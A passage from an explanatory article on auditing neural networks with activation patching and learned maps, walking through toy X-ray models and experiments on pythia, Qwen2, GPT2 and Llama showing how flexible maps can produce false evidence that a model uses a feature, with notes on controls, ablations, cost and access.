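This is enough to make model I appear to use the tag. Suppose every bit is coded as −1 or 1, and the first layer of each test model has one unit per input bit. In model I, the tag unit has no connection to the output. Suppose also that the map reads the tag unit and writes to both the tag unit and the core-signal unit. Changing the tag from −1 to 1 then changes the core signal from $c$ to $c+2$, which is positive whether $c$ was −1 or 1. Changing the tag from 1 to −1 gives $c-2$, which is always negative. The patched output therefore matches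 the new tag every time. The table compares this patch's flip rate with those of ordinary patches from an X-ray with the other hospital's tag, border and font.

| Model | Tag unit | Tag, border and font units | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| T | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| R | 2% | 2% | 82% |
| M | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary patches give the same results as swapping the inputs, because each unit copies one bit. The learned map makes the outputs of models I, T and R all follow the new tag. Model I's flip rate is 82% instead of 100% only because its original answer already matched the new tag on the other 18% of inputs.

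Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. One direction must separate the inputs by the feature, another must control the output, and the two groups of inputs must lie far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. These conditions do not require the model to use the feature for that output. A rotation can also create a parasite, but under stricter conditions.

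### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the thought experiment on real models. They trained a map to make masculine subjects go with singular verbs and feminine subjects with plural ones, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 for testing. The map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. It had strong effects across the layers of pythia-1b, a small open language model.

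In Qwen2-1.5b, the map changed the log odds of the two verb forms by 2.83 at its best layer, multiplying the odds by about 17. A rotation alone changed the log odds by 2.03, a factor of about 8 in the odds. In GPT2-medium, restricting the map to rotations made little difference, with the two kinds of map reaching 2.46 and 2.53. For comparison, a map trained on the real dependence of the verb on the subject's number reached 4.3, a factor of about 74.

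Swapping "man" and "woman" directly shows that this is a false alarm. All the subjects were singular, and the model preferred singular verbs after both words, so the swap doesn't change the preferred verb form. This can't prove that gender plays no internal part, because effects along real paths can cancel each other out, but it does show that the learned map's effect differs from the effect of changing the word.

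The second experiment is harder to dismiss because its hypothesis was plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a 1 into the tens column, and a model might do something similar. If it does, copying the "no carry" signal from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is over 99% accurate on such sums, a rotation couldn't produce this change reliably, but the more flexible map could, and it worked best at layer 20.

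Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to change the answer by a number $n$ when the carry changed. For every $n$ from 1 to 10, the patched answer was right at least 96.6% of the time. There is no reason for a model to add 3 when it carries a 1, yet the map for 3 also scored well, so the high score for 10 is weak evidence that the map found the model's own carrying step. An auditor can run the same control by checking whether the method also reports dependences that the model is very unlikely to have.

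They also removed the two dimensions that the map used for the carry. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. After removing random pairs of dimensions, it averaged 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The model can therefore add well without the carry dimensions, but it may still use them when they are present. Removing them lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random pairs did, and Sutter and colleagues note that other components can compensate for what an ablation removes.

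In their most informative check, they moved prompts to many points in the plane of the two dimensions and recorded how the output changed. With the parasite features, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. With genuine number agreement, inputs with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. If a direction explains how the model normally works, unpatched inputs should already lie in the region that produces their outputs.

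### Limits of learned maps

These results make it hard for an auditor to choose a map. A rotation may miss a feature that the model stores in a more complicated form, so its failure isn't evidence that the model ignores the feature. For example, rotations couldn't find carrying in Llama, though the model must handle it somehow. A more flexible map may find the feature but may also connect unrelated directions. Earlier work by Sutter and others (2025) showed that any network can appear to carry out any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

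Joshi and colleagues recommend stating three things about any such claim: the quantity to estimate, the kinds of intervention the claim covers, and the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. For an audit of a hospital tag, the quantity might be the change in the predicted probability of pneumonia when the auditor copies all activations at layer 10 from the swapped image. A large change would support the claim that this patch affects the diagnosis on the tested X-rays, but it would fit several accounts of how the later layers use the information.

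A learned direction is best treated as a clue about which inputs to test. If it suggests that the tag matters for scans from a rare type of scanner, the auditor can collect such scans and swap their tags. If the model's prediction flips on any of these real scans, the claim that it ignores the tag is false, whether or not the model normally uses the learned direction.

### Cost and access

Each patch takes one run of the model, in addition to the two runs that any swap needs. The table gives the number of runs for one pair of inputs in a model with 144 heads.

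| Search | Runs per input pair |
|---|---|
| One mediator, or one whole layer | 3 |
| Each head separately | 146 |
| Greedy search for ten heads | 1,397 |
| Every pair of heads | 10,298 |

With 300 input pairs, testing each head takes 43,800 runs, and the greedy search takes about 419,000.

Learning a map adds training time, usually at every layer. On one A40 GPU, Sutter and colleagues needed 2 minutes per layer for pythia-1b and 95 minutes per layer for the carrying experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, searching all 32 layers of Llama would take about 51 hours.

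Access is often the bigger obstacle. Patching requires software that can read and overwrite activations during a run, which usually means having the model's weights. Training a map also requires gradients through the layers after the patch. An outside auditor who can only send inputs to a hosted model and read its answers needs the developer to run the tests or provide an interface for them.
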